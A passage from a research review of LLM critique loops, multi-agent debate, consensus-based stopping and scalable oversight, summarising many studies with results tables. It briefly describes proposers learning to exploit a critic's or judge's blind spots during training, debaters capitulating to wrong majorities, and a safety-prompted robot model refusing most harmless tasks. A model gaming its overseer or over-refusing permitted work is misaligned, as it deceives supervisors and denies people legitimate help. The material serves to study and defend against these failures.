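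The researchers then added a filter from the older theory. Before an agent sees the others' numbers, a program sorts them and discards the B highest and the B lowest. With B equal to 1, for example, the list 2, 19, 20, 22, 23, 24, 48 becomes 19, 20, 22, 23, 24. With this filter, the groups agreed in nearly every run. In a test with no disrupters, a filter set for six disrupters raised agreement from 60% to 100%, which suggests that the filter also helps by narrowing the agents' options.

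This success came partly because the disrupters pushed towards very high or very low numbers, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler disrupter could propose numbers from the middle of the range. Most of the tests also used only 10 runs per setting.

Written critiques have no highest or lowest value, so the filter doesn't apply to them directly, though it could work on scores. If three critics rate a proposal 8, 7 and 1 out of 10, the average is 5.3 but the median is 7, so one critic that always gives low scores can't block the proposal alone. However, the low score might come from the only critic that noticed a real error, so a program that uses the median should still check the reason for that score.

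Another advantage of a critique loop over these groups is that the critics never have to agree with each other, because the surrounding program can count their verdicts and apply a rule.

### Dissent that fits the case

Wang, Yan and colleagues designed their "Catfish Agent" to keep some of the benefit of dissent without objecting every time. It joins a group of models that are discussing a medical question and challenges them when they seem to be agreeing without good grounds. The system adjusts it in two ways:

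- Difficulty. A moderator model rates the case as basic, intermediate or advanced. In a basic case, the agent only reviews the moderator's diagnosis and comments if it finds a meaningful gap. In an advanced case, it chooses its own medical role and moves between teams.
- Strength of agreement. The agent asks gentle questions when the others are starting to converge on thin evidence, and challenges them directly when they agree quickly and uncritically.

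The agent can also decline to intervene. In one kidney disease case, it challenged one team over the patient's blood pressure and potassium but did not challenge the next team. In intermediate cases, the discussion stops if two challenges in a row produce no real disagreement, and the moderator makes the final decision.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately, using GPT-4o on hard questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last column covers only intermediate cases.

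| Arrangement | Accuracy | Silent agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 61.8% |
| Advises the moderator only | 39% | 51.5% |
| Joins the team only | 44% | 33.3% |
| Both, with a neutral tone | 45% | 23.3% |
| Both, with an adjusted tone | 50% | 17.1% |

These results favour well-placed dissent over none. The evidence for adjusting its tone is weaker. The percentages suggest about 100 questions, so the last two rows differ by about five. The moderator also re-sorted the cases each time, and the number it classed as intermediate varied from 30 to 43. Most importantly, the study didn't test an agent that always objects, so it can't show that the freedom to stay silent produced any of the gain. The full system also did worse than several simpler methods on one of the nine sets of questions, which the researchers attribute to that set's many easy cases.

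A different way to restrain a critic is to limit what it may object to. Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *MADRA*, built a system that decides whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Several models debate whether it is safe, and a critic scores each argument from 0 to 100 on four criteria:

- whether the conclusion follows from the evidence
- whether the argument identifies the relevant hazards
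- whether it relies on objects and conditions that are really present
- whether its verdict is clear

The third criterion targets invented dangers, such as a broken wire that the instruction never mentioned. The debate ends early if the models all agree. If they reach the round limit without agreeing, the majority decides, so the system can't deadlock.

With GPT-4, the debating system refused 92% of unsafe instructions and completed 73% of safe ones. A single model prompted to consider safety refused 85% of the unsafe instructions but completed only 32% of the safe ones, because it judged many harmless tasks to be dangerous. The debating system also had a planner that drew on past successes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the four criteria contributed.

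Criteria also have to suit the task, as the checklist prompt for data cleaning showed when it led a critic to reject valid answers.

### Letting someone else decide

A third party can break a deadlock without the critic giving in, as the judge does in Liang and colleagues' method. When the researchers made debates run for a fixed number of rounds, translations were best after the first round and worse than when the judge could end them early.

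The judge does not solve the problem of required dissent, because it still has to distinguish sound objections from invented ones. In 200 debates between two copies of GPT-3.5, a GPT-3.5 judge chose the side required to disagree in 104 debates and the first side in 87, with 9 ties. That preference may be reasonable when first answers are usually wrong, as they often were on these deliberately misleading sentences, but it would be harmful on easier material.

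The choice of judge also affects which side wins. When GPT-3.5 argued first and GPT-4 opposed it, a GPT-3.5 judge picked GPT-4's side 114 times out of 200 and a GPT-4 judge picked it 136 times. Liang and colleagues see this as bias towards the judge's own model. The difference could also arise because GPT-4 is better at recognising good translations.

More debaters may also help. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), a study of how agreeable and resistant personas affect a debate, reports that disagreement collapsed less often and accuracy was higher with three debaters than with two.

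### Training a proposer to face constant opposition

Instead of restraining the critic, developers can train the proposer to judge objections better. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, did this with a single model that argues against itself. Each training exercise has three steps:

1. The model answers a question that has a known answer.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer, even if it appears correct. It doesn't see the answer key.
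3. The model returns to its first role, rules on whether the objection's answer is right, and then gives a final answer.

The critic is designed to object whether or not the answer is correct. If the model faced objections only when it was wrong, it could learn to concede every time. Training rewards the first answer, the ruling and the final answer, but not the objection, so the model has no incentive to weaken its objections.

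The reward gives 1 point for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. It subtracts 0.5 for dropping a correct answer or rejecting a valid correction. The table shows the total when the ruling matches what the model then does.

| First answer | Objection's answer | Final answer | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps its own | 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Adopts the objection's | 0.5 |
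| Wrong | Right | Adopts the objection's | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps its own | −0.5 |

The correct decision is worth 1.9 points more than the wrong one in both situations, so the reward favours neither stubbornness nor giving way.

To test the result, the researchers asked each model 327 questions and had 17 challengers object to its answers. The percentages below show how often each model ended with the right answer.

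| Model | Own answer right, challenger wrong | Challenger right, own answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B before training | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B after training | 89.5% | 55.4% |

Before training, both models gave in to most objections, good or bad. Afterwards they defended right answers far better but also refused many more valid corrections. For Qwen3-8B, the rate of defending right answers rose by 35.6 points, and the rate of accepting valid corrections fell by 30.8. At those average rates, the training helps if the model is right in more than about 46% of the disputes where exactly one side is right. It could therefore do harm in a loop whose critic is usually right when the two disagree. However, the rates vary with the challenger, and the trained models improved overall against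 at least 16 of the 17 challengers.

Training did more than make the models more stubborn. Qwen3-8B's decisions came to depend more on which side was right. The ratio of its odds of keeping a right answer to its odds of keeping a wrong one rose from 6.0 before training to 9.1 afterwards. A model that ignores the merits of an objection would have a ratio of 1.

With training, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy after the challenge rose from 50.0% to 55.9% on nine public tests where each model faced its own objections. The content of the objections mattered, since the gain was only 2.7 points when Abbasloo and Cheng trained the model against a challenge unrelated to its answer. When the larger Qwen3-14B wrote the objections, the gain was 5.1 points, so a stronger opponent was no better than the model itself.

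All of this training depended on questions whose answers a program could check. A moderation team could build similar exercises from posts people have already labelled, but it would have to include enough cases where the objection is right. Otherwise the model could earn its reward by refusing every correction.

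## Agreement as a signal to stop

Many loops end when the critic accepts the answer or, in loops between peers, when every model gives the same answer. This rule makes sense only if agreement is evidence that the answer is right, which depends on how the models came to agree.

If the proposer and the critic end up with the same label for the harassment post, the final record doesn't show why they agree. The proposer may have changed its label for a good reason, as it did when the critic pointed out the quotation, or it may have given in because the critic kept objecting. Both models may also have misread the quotation from the start and so never disagreed.

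To separate these cases, designers can have each model write its answer before it sees the other's. They can also rerun the exchange with the critic's reasons deleted, or replaced by reasons about a different post, to see whether the proposer was responding to the argument or only to the disagreement.

| How the models came to agree | Answers before contact | Rerun without the real reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
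| A good reason | Different | The proposer usually keeps its answer |
| Capitulation | Different | The proposer gives way anyway |
| A shared error | The same, and wrong | Nothing changes |

Neither check catches a convincing argument for a wrong answer, because the proposer really is responding to the argument. To detect this problem, designers need questions with known answers, so that they can compare how often the proposer gives in to correct and incorrect objections, as Abbasloo and Cheng did.

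### Right answers abandoned

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested whether debate helps when the models differ in ability. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which on their own got 75%, 57% and 42% of common-sense questions right. Each model answered, read the others' answers and reasoning, and updated its answer over two rounds. They then compared a majority vote over the first answers with one over the last. They used 100 questions from each of three tests and repeated everything five times. The table gives the change in points for seven of the ten groups.

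| Group | Common sense | Academic knowledge | Grade-school maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three GPT | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two GPT, one Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 cases across the ten groups, including every group on the common-sense questions. Wynn and her coauthors stress that accuracy fell even where the stronger models were in the majority. The drop is clear for two Llamas and a Mistral, which lost about 7 to 8 points on every test, but much less clear for two GPTs and a Mistral, whose losses are about the size of the standard errors. All three models are also small or old by now.

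Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two models agreed with it, which Wynn and colleagues interpret as a sign of social influence.

Giving way when outnumbered can be reasonable. Suppose three models each get 75% of five-option questions right, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If two of them agree and the third disagrees, the pair is right about 91% of the time and the third model about 8%. The third model should switch even if it can find no fault in its reasoning. This advice fails when the pair is much weaker than the third model or shares an error, and the third model may be unable to detect either problem.

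The researchers also tried to make the models prioritise accuracy. A new prompt offered one point for each correct answer and none otherwise, and told the models to maximise their total. It did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases these increased. One plausible explanation is that the models switched because they couldn't identify the right answer, rather than to reach agreement.

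### Agreeable and resistant debaters

Prompts that directly target agreeableness have also had small effects. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* tested eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony above accuracy. It tried every combination of these prompts, with no prompt as another option, on pairs of debaters built from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

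Their main measure is how often a debate failed to end with everyone on the right answer, counting only questions on which the debaters disagreed at first and at least one was right. Without any of the eight prompts, pairs failed on 80% to 86% of such common-sense questions. A coin toss between the two answers would fail half the time. However, the failures include debates still unresolved after five rounds, so the measure overstates how often a right debater gave way. When a judge had to choose between the answers, the failure rate fell to between 36% and 41%.

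The Qwen pair did worst with two peacemakers, as one would expect. The researchers recommend mixing agreeable and resistant debaters because the best settings generally combined the two, but their results support this only weakly. Two copies of Qwen scored between 81.98% and 83.87% on the common-sense questions depending on the prompts, and 83.62% without them, so the best of 45 combinations gained about three questions over using no prompts. When Qwen debated Llama, two troublemakers got the best result on that test. The largest gap between the best and worst settings anywhere was 5.9 points, and picking the best of many settings on the same questions used to score them exaggerates such gaps.

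The paper's evidence for capitulation has a similar weakness. GPT-5-mini rated how far each debater echoed the others, and these ratings had a 0.90 correlation with how often debaters abandoned right answers. But GPT-5-mini's instructions were to look for debaters that changed their answer to match the others without reasoning of their own, so some of the correlation is built in.

### Agreement with and without contact

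The best experiment for separating the causes of agreement is one that also measures it when the models never meet. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran ten copies of one small model on each question. Every copy answered once and then revised its answer twice, under one of three conditions:

- Debate: each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning.
- Unrelated text: each copy read the same amount of peer reasoning, but about other problems.
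- Alone: each copy saw only its own previous answer.

A vote over the ten final answers decided the result. Agreement in the table is the average share of copies that gave the most common answer.

| Model and test | Accuracy, debate | Unrelated text | Alone | Agreement, debate | Agreement, alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
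| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, knowledge | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |

Most of the agreement was present without any contact between the copies. Copies of Qwen that never saw each other's work agreed 82% of the time on the knowledge questions, although their vote was right on only 67%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. During debate, there were about a quarter of these questions on which none of the ten copies produced the right answer, so no voting method could have selected it.

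For Qwen and Llama, debate raised agreement by a further 8 to 21 points, while accuracy was 2 to 6 points lower than for copies working alone. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. A program that judged reliability by agreement alone would still have rated the debates higher, although their answers were wrong at least as often.

Ministral's collapse on the maths questions has a different cause. Its copies abandoned 70% of their right answers after reading their peers' responses, but they also agreed less than before, so they weren't converging on a majority view. Unrelated text alone accounts for 17 of the 28 points lost. Long stretches of other models' reasoning seem to have confused this model regardless of their content.

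Bertalanič and Fortuna report that copies adopted the majority's previous answer up to 85.5% of the time, and call this sycophancy. The figure comes from Qwen on the knowledge questions, where isolated copies gave the most common answer 81.7% of the time. The gap between debate and isolation is therefore the safer measure of conformity. Showing each copy two peers instead of nine reduced the adoption rate only a little, and never raised accuracy above that of copies working alone. Debate also used two to three and a half times as many tokens. The researchers note that the results apply to unguided debate among copies of one small model.

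### Whether talk can raise expected accuracy

*Debate or Vote*, by Choi, Zhu and Li, gives a theoretical reason to expect little from such exchanges. It models debate as a random process in which each agent adjusts its beliefs to the answers it reads. It proves that an agent's belief in the right answer stays the same on average from one round to the next, which makes that belief a martingale. A particular debate can still move agents towards the right answer or away from it.

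Under this model, debate can still make the agents agree more and become more certain without making them more accurate. If their average belief in the right answer starts at 70% and every debate ends with all of them certain of the same answer, that answer will be right 70% of the time.

The result depends on agents that respond to one another's answers without checking the arguments. Choi and his coauthors themselves found that debate helped more when they biased the updates towards correct answers. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, go further and blame the instructions that debaters usually receive. In their analysis, messages M can help a judge who already has the material X₀ only if they carry further information about the right answer Y:

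I(Y; M | X₀) > 0

A judge may learn nothing from debaters who try to win, just as it may learn nothing from an oppositional critic's verdict. Debaters who try to agree drop their disagreements, including the ones that would have changed the judge's mind. Chen and colleagues therefore ask debaters to add whatever the other side has missed, to support their claims with exact quotations that a program can check, and to point out weaknesses in their own case.

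The experiments used six pairs of different models to decide whether a model's response contained a mistake. Perfectly combining the two models' verdicts would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors, so discussion had room to improve accuracy. Debates that aimed at consensus scored close to the average of the two models, so a strong model did worse paired with a weak one than alone. Only the collaborative version beat the stronger model on average.

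These experiments are more persuasive than the accompanying theorem, which ranks collaborative debate first, consensus second and competition last. The theorem compares the worst outcome of competitive debate with the best outcomes of the other two. It also defines collaborative debaters as agents whose goal is to inform the judge, but prompting a model to adopt that goal doesn't guarantee that it will.

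*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from simulated investing. Agents with different specialities proposed portfolios, criticised each other's and revised their own, and their portfolios became more alike. An intervention that preserved their disagreement raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by 0.14. This improvement was modest, and the debating system beat a portfolio split equally between the available stocks only a third of the time.

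### Unanimous and wrong

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often stopping at unanimity produces a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B answered 4,158 ten-option questions from eight subjects, then exchanged answers and reasoning for three more rounds. Of the 1,963 questions on which they disagreed at first, 469 (23.9%) ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. The share was 12.1% in mathematics and 34.8% in law.

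By the last round, the models agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions. Of these, 117 came from the 2,195 questions on which they had agreed from the start, and the other 469 from questions on which they had first disagreed. The models were therefore unanimously wrong on about 5% of the questions they agreed on before any contact, compared with about a quarter of those they agreed on only after discussion. Disputed questions are harder, which explains at least part of the difference, but a program that has to decide whether to stop faces the same mix of easier and harder questions, so it should record whether the models agreed before or after they talked.

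Wang and colleagues attribute the 469 cases to social reinforcement, but their counts don't show in how many of these disputes at least one model was right at the start, so they don't establish this cause. If all three models started with different wrong answers, they could converge on one of them without any model giving up a right answer.

### Waiting until agreement is stable

Another approach is to wait and see whether the agreement lasts. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three models that answer 17, 17 and 13 to a problem whose answer is 13. After they exchange reasoning, one switches from 17 to 13, which makes 13 the majority answer. A program that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17.

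Their rule sets how many models must agree and for how many consecutive rounds. If both numbers are two, the switch to 13 restarts the count, and the program returns 13 once that answer has kept its majority for another round.

Ruan and colleagues prove that answers never get worse under their procedure, but they assume that a model that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. The switches from right to wrong in the experiments above contradict this. To support the assumption, they had DeepSeek-R1 and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B read each other's solutions. DeepSeek-R1 changed only 1 answer in 100 on grade-school maths and 1 in 100 on academic knowledge, so a strong model can at least ignore a weak one. Llama's score rose from 43% to 79% on the knowledge questions, which is odd, because DeepSeek-R1 scored only 62%. Llama would have had to pick the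 right answer from conflicting ones far more reliably than DeepSeek-R1 did.

A stability rule filters out short-lived agreement but does little to catch capitulation. Once every model has adopted the same wrong answer, none is likely to bring up the alternative, so the agreement will probably last as many rounds as the rule requires.

The clearer benefit is speed. The models converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on grade-school problems and 4.1 on competition problems, so any fixed number of rounds is too many for some questions and too few for others. The system also stops waiting for slow models once enough of the others agree. It ran 1.2 to 20 times faster than comparable systems, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs.

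### Stopping when one answer is left

Wang and colleagues propose replacing the question "do the models agree?" with "which answers can we not yet rule out?" They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores of unknown quality into a set of answers with a known error rate. It works as follows:

1. Each model gives a probability for every possible answer, and the program averages them. Call the average P(y) for answer y.
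2. The program runs the same debate on n calibration questions with known answers. For each, it records the score 1 − P(right answer), which is high when the models gave the right answer little weight.
3. It sorts these scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the designers will tolerate. Call this score q.
4. For a new question, it keeps every answer with P(y) of at least 1 − q.
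5. If one answer remains, the program acts on it. If several remain, it sends them to a person as a shortlist, and if none does, a person reviews the whole question.

Suppose a moderation team has 99 labelled posts and sets α to 5%. It takes the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.90, the program keeps every label with an average probability of at least 10%. A post that the models rate 96% "not harassment" keeps only that label, so the program acts on it. A post they rate 62% to 38% keeps both labels and goes to a moderator.

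The method works even if the models' probabilities are badly off, because it relies only on ranking. If the new post comes from the same source as the calibration posts, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 95% chance of falling within the first 95, in which case the right label is in the set.

That guarantee holds on average across all questions, so it doesn't mean that a set with one answer is right 95% of the time. It also holds only for a round that the designers choose in advance. A program that checks after every round and stops at the first set with one answer has several chances to stop while a wrong answer happens to be ahead, and Wang and colleagues don't claim coverage for that rule.

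They counted how often the final set still held more than one answer on questions that ended in unanimity, with α at 5%.

| Questions | Wrong agreements flagged | Right agreements flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All subjects, simple threshold | 79.4% | 26.8% |

Across all subjects, 14.6% of unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 4% of those that the method did not flag. The program achieved this lower error rate by leaving the doubtful cases to people, without improving the models' reasoning.

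The row for law shows how this can go wrong. The models had often given the right answer almost no probability, so the calibration kept any option with a probability of at least 0.3%, and the average set held 7 of the 10 options. Nearly every question went to a person, whether or not the models were right. When the program could stop as soon as a set held only one answer, it settled only 6.2% of law questions by itself. It was right on 90.0% of those it settled before the last round, compared with 67.9% for stopping at unanimity.

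A much simpler rule does about as well, as the last row of the table shows. Under this rule, the program acts only when the average probability of the top answer is at least 95%. Wang and colleagues report this result and argue that their method's contribution is the guarantee and the shortlist. The simple threshold seems enough for a loop that only needs a rule for when to call a person.

### Ten chances to accept a bad answer

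A loop with a separate critic usually stops at the first acceptance, so the risk of ending on a bad proposal grows with each one the critic reviews, even if its error rate stays the same. If the critic wrongly accepts 5% of bad proposals and judges each one independently, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For twenty, it is about 64%.

The extra errors occur on tasks that the proposer can't do. Suppose it can't do 300 of 1,000 tasks. If it makes one attempt at each, the critic wrongly accepts 15 answers. If it makes up to ten attempts at each, the critic wrongly accepts about 120. A designer who sees more tasks finish as the round limit rises might mistake these errors for progress.

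The true figure is lower if the critic tends to repeat its earlier verdicts, and higher if the proposer learns from each rejection what the critic misses. The critique makes this learning easier because it shows what the critic checks for.

The simplest protection is to divide the tolerated chance of a false acceptance among the attempts. Allowing 0.5% at each of ten attempts keeps the total at or below 5%, even if the decisions depend on one another. This requires knowing the critic's false acceptance rate at every attempt, including the tenth, when the proposer has already revised its answer nine times using the critic's feedback.

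### A bound that survives an adaptive proposer

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, deal with that last difficulty. They assume a cheap critic that scores every proposal and an expensive check that is right by definition but too costly to run each time. Their procedure limits the expected share of accepted proposals that the expensive check would reject. If the loop returns a single proposal, this is the chance of returning a bad one. The basic version works like this:

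1. Collect complete past runs of the loop, and use the expensive check to label the proposal in every round as right or wrong.
2. When a new run reaches round t, take the critic's latest scores and mix them with the scores from round t of past runs in which the proposal was wrong.
3. Place a bet on which entry in the mixture is the new one. The program divides one unit of money among the entries, giving more to those whose scores look typical of right proposals.
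4. Multiply the stake on the new entry by the number of entries. Call the result E.
5. Accept the proposal if E is large enough.

The bet measures evidence. If the new proposal is wrong, its scores come from the same distribution as those of past wrong proposals, so no betting strategy can tell it apart from them better than chance, and E averages at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 100 at most 1% of the time. If the loop has ten rounds and the designers tolerate a 10% chance of error overall, they can allow 1% per round and accept a proposal only when E is at least 100. With 199 past wrong proposals and 60% of the money on the new one, E is 200 × 0.6 = 120, so the program accepts the proposal.

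This is safe against a proposer that adapts because it compares round eight only with round eight of earlier runs. If proposers tend to have found the critic's weak spots by round eight, wrong proposals in the past runs will also have high scores, so a high score will no longer earn much of the money.

The basic version tends to be too strict, so Hegazy and colleagues use a second batch of labelled runs to find how far they can loosen the thresholds while keeping the average error within the limit. In a simulation, they made the critic's scores drift towards a wrong target over 50 rounds. With a tolerated error of 10%, the loosened procedure produced 8.2% false acceptances, and the basic version produced far fewer than the limit allowed. They also tested the procedure on protein design, using 300 labelled runs for each of two generators and a slow structure-prediction program as the check.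 They did not test it with a language model as the critic.

The main assumption is that the new run comes from the same source as the past ones. The proposer can adapt in any way within a run, but a new model, a new prompt or a different mix of tasks breaks the guarantee until somebody labels fresh runs. The method also needs many labels. E cannot exceed the number of entries, so reaching 100 takes at least 99 past wrong proposals from the same round.

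The basic version will also accept nothing if the critic is weak. If a critic accepts 90% of right proposals and 5% of wrong ones, an acceptance is 18 times as likely for a right proposal, so one acceptance can raise E only to about 18, well short of the 100 needed. Two independent acceptances could raise it to about 18 × 18 = 324, which would suffice with enough past runs. A second review by the same critic would add much less, because it would probably overlook the same faults.

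## Critics as an aid to a weaker judge

In the loops described so far, the proposer uses the critique to revise its answer. A critique can also help a judge decide whether the answer is right, which matters most when the proposer is more capable than its supervisor. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses the term scalable oversight for research on procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

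*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes between using the judge's decision to catch a bad answer before anyone relies on it and using it to train the proposer. In training, for example, a small model could grade a much larger model's moderation labels, and the larger model could receive a reward for each label the small model accepts.

### Why a wrong acceptance can cost more

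*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) argues that accepting a wrong answer during training reinforces the proposer's flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

The second half of this argument understates the harm of wrong rejections under some training methods. The method behind the Caddie adviser, for example, lowers the probability of any output that scores below its group's average, so a good answer that the judge wrongly rejects would become rarer. Wrong acceptances are still the greater danger. Once a proposer finds a type of wrong answer that the judge accepts, training leads it to produce more of that type, and the judge's error rate rises. If the judge wrongly rejects a good answer, however, the proposer can often find another that the judge accepts.

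### The record before May 2026

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested judges on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Each debater had to defend one of two answers. The table shows the judges' accuracy.

| Judge | No help | One model argues | Two models debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People without expertise | 60% | 78% | 88% |
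| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The debaters could quote evidence that the judge could not otherwise see, so part of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. However, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were more persuasive than people, but that arguing for the truth helped them less than it helped people.

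Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. That baseline is easy to beat, because the adviser defends a false answer half the time. According to Elasky and his coauthors, debate helped little or not at all when the judge could already see all the material.

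McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave critiques directly to people in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then compared critiques of it. They rated how comprehensive each critique was, and separately rated whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, because a critique can correctly describe a serious bug and also make a false claim. The critiques helped people find bugs, just as Saunders and colleagues had found that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, but the critics also invented some bugs.

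In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026), Elasky and Nakasako found that debate led to less accurate verdicts than one-sided argument in 11 of 16 conditions and more accurate verdicts in only one. In the worst case, two GPT-5-mini models each wrote a program and then debated, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. The judge endorsed 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 39% when the two models argued separately and 30% when it saw only the programs.

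The researchers first attributed the 90% figure to judges endorsing plausible arguments. By May, they attributed it to the benchmark, BigCodeBench. A review flagged problems with 646 of its 1,140 tasks. Some of the benchmark's tests rejected programs that met the written instructions, so a judge that accepted such a program was counted as wrong. Both explanations could be partly true. The researchers switched to other tasks for the May study.

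### An answer, a critic and a weaker judge

The May experiment works like this:

1. A strong model, the proposer, answers a problem.
2. A second copy of it, the critic, reads the answer and decides whether to agree or disagree.
3. The proposer and the critic each write two speeches. In each round they write at the same time, and neither can switch sides.
4. A weaker judge reads the problem, the answer and the speeches, then marks the answer right or wrong.

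Nobody revises the answer. The judge sees the whole problem, so the critic can only help the judge check the evidence it already has.

The main baseline is "open consultancy", in which the proposer defends its own answer and there is no critic. This is a fairer baseline than one where an adviser has to argue for a random answer, because the proposer chooses what to defend. In one shorter version, the judge sees only the answer, and in another it also sees the critic's opening message.

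The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, whose solutions were marked by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the answer must match a hidden grid exactly. The researchers measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying right answers and wrong answers. A judge that accepts every answer when 75% are right has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because its F1 score for identifying wrong answers is zero.

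The table shows how many points higher, out of 100, macro-F1 was with debate than with the proposer arguing alone. The solve rates are the shares of problems that the proposer and the judge each solve unaided.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solve rates | Gain | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
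| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

The critic clearly helped in three pairs. In the other two, the study could have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points. The first pair's 14-point gain is probably too high, because the judge's original prompt lowered the baseline. That prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through the code independently. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better when the proposer argued alone, and the critic's gain fell to 7.3 points. The researchers didn't repeat this check on the two logic pairs.

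Extra computation doesn't explain the gain on the first pair. Adding a second proposer that defended its own answer raised macro-F1 only from 0.695 to 0.717, compared with 0.833 for debate.

### Which errors the critic prevented

The next table separates the two kinds of error for the pairs that benefited. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer, and the second is the percentage that rejected a right one.

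| Judge | Answer only | Proposer argues alone | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0, 4.7 | 16.0, 3.5 | 8.7, 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3, 10.8 | 18.3, 0.8 | 8.3, 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0, 21.0 | 27.7, 2.5 | 18.5, 0.8 |

On the logic puzzles, when a proposer argued alone, its explanations helped the judge recognise right answers but also made wrong ones more convincing, so the judge accepted more of both. With the critic added, the judge rejected many of the wrong answers it had been accepting, without going back to rejecting right ones.

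Compared with a proposer arguing alone, a critic mostly helps by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, as Elasky and his coauthors emphasise. But Opus 4.5 accepted wrong answers slightly more often in debate than when it saw only the answer. Its improvement over that baseline came from accepting more right answers.

### A critic that classifies better than the judge

In all five pairs, including the two that gained nothing, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone doesn't make a critic useful. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that better distinguish the pairs that gained from the two that didn't. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

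The table compares the pairs under both conditions. "With critique" means that the judge saw the answer and the critic's opening message. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking.

| Judge | Judge's errors, answer only | Critic's errors | Judge's errors, with critique | Checked, answer only | Checked, with critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
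| Qwen3.5-35B | 22% | 11% | 11% | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 9% | 9% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 22% | 20% | 98% | 100% |
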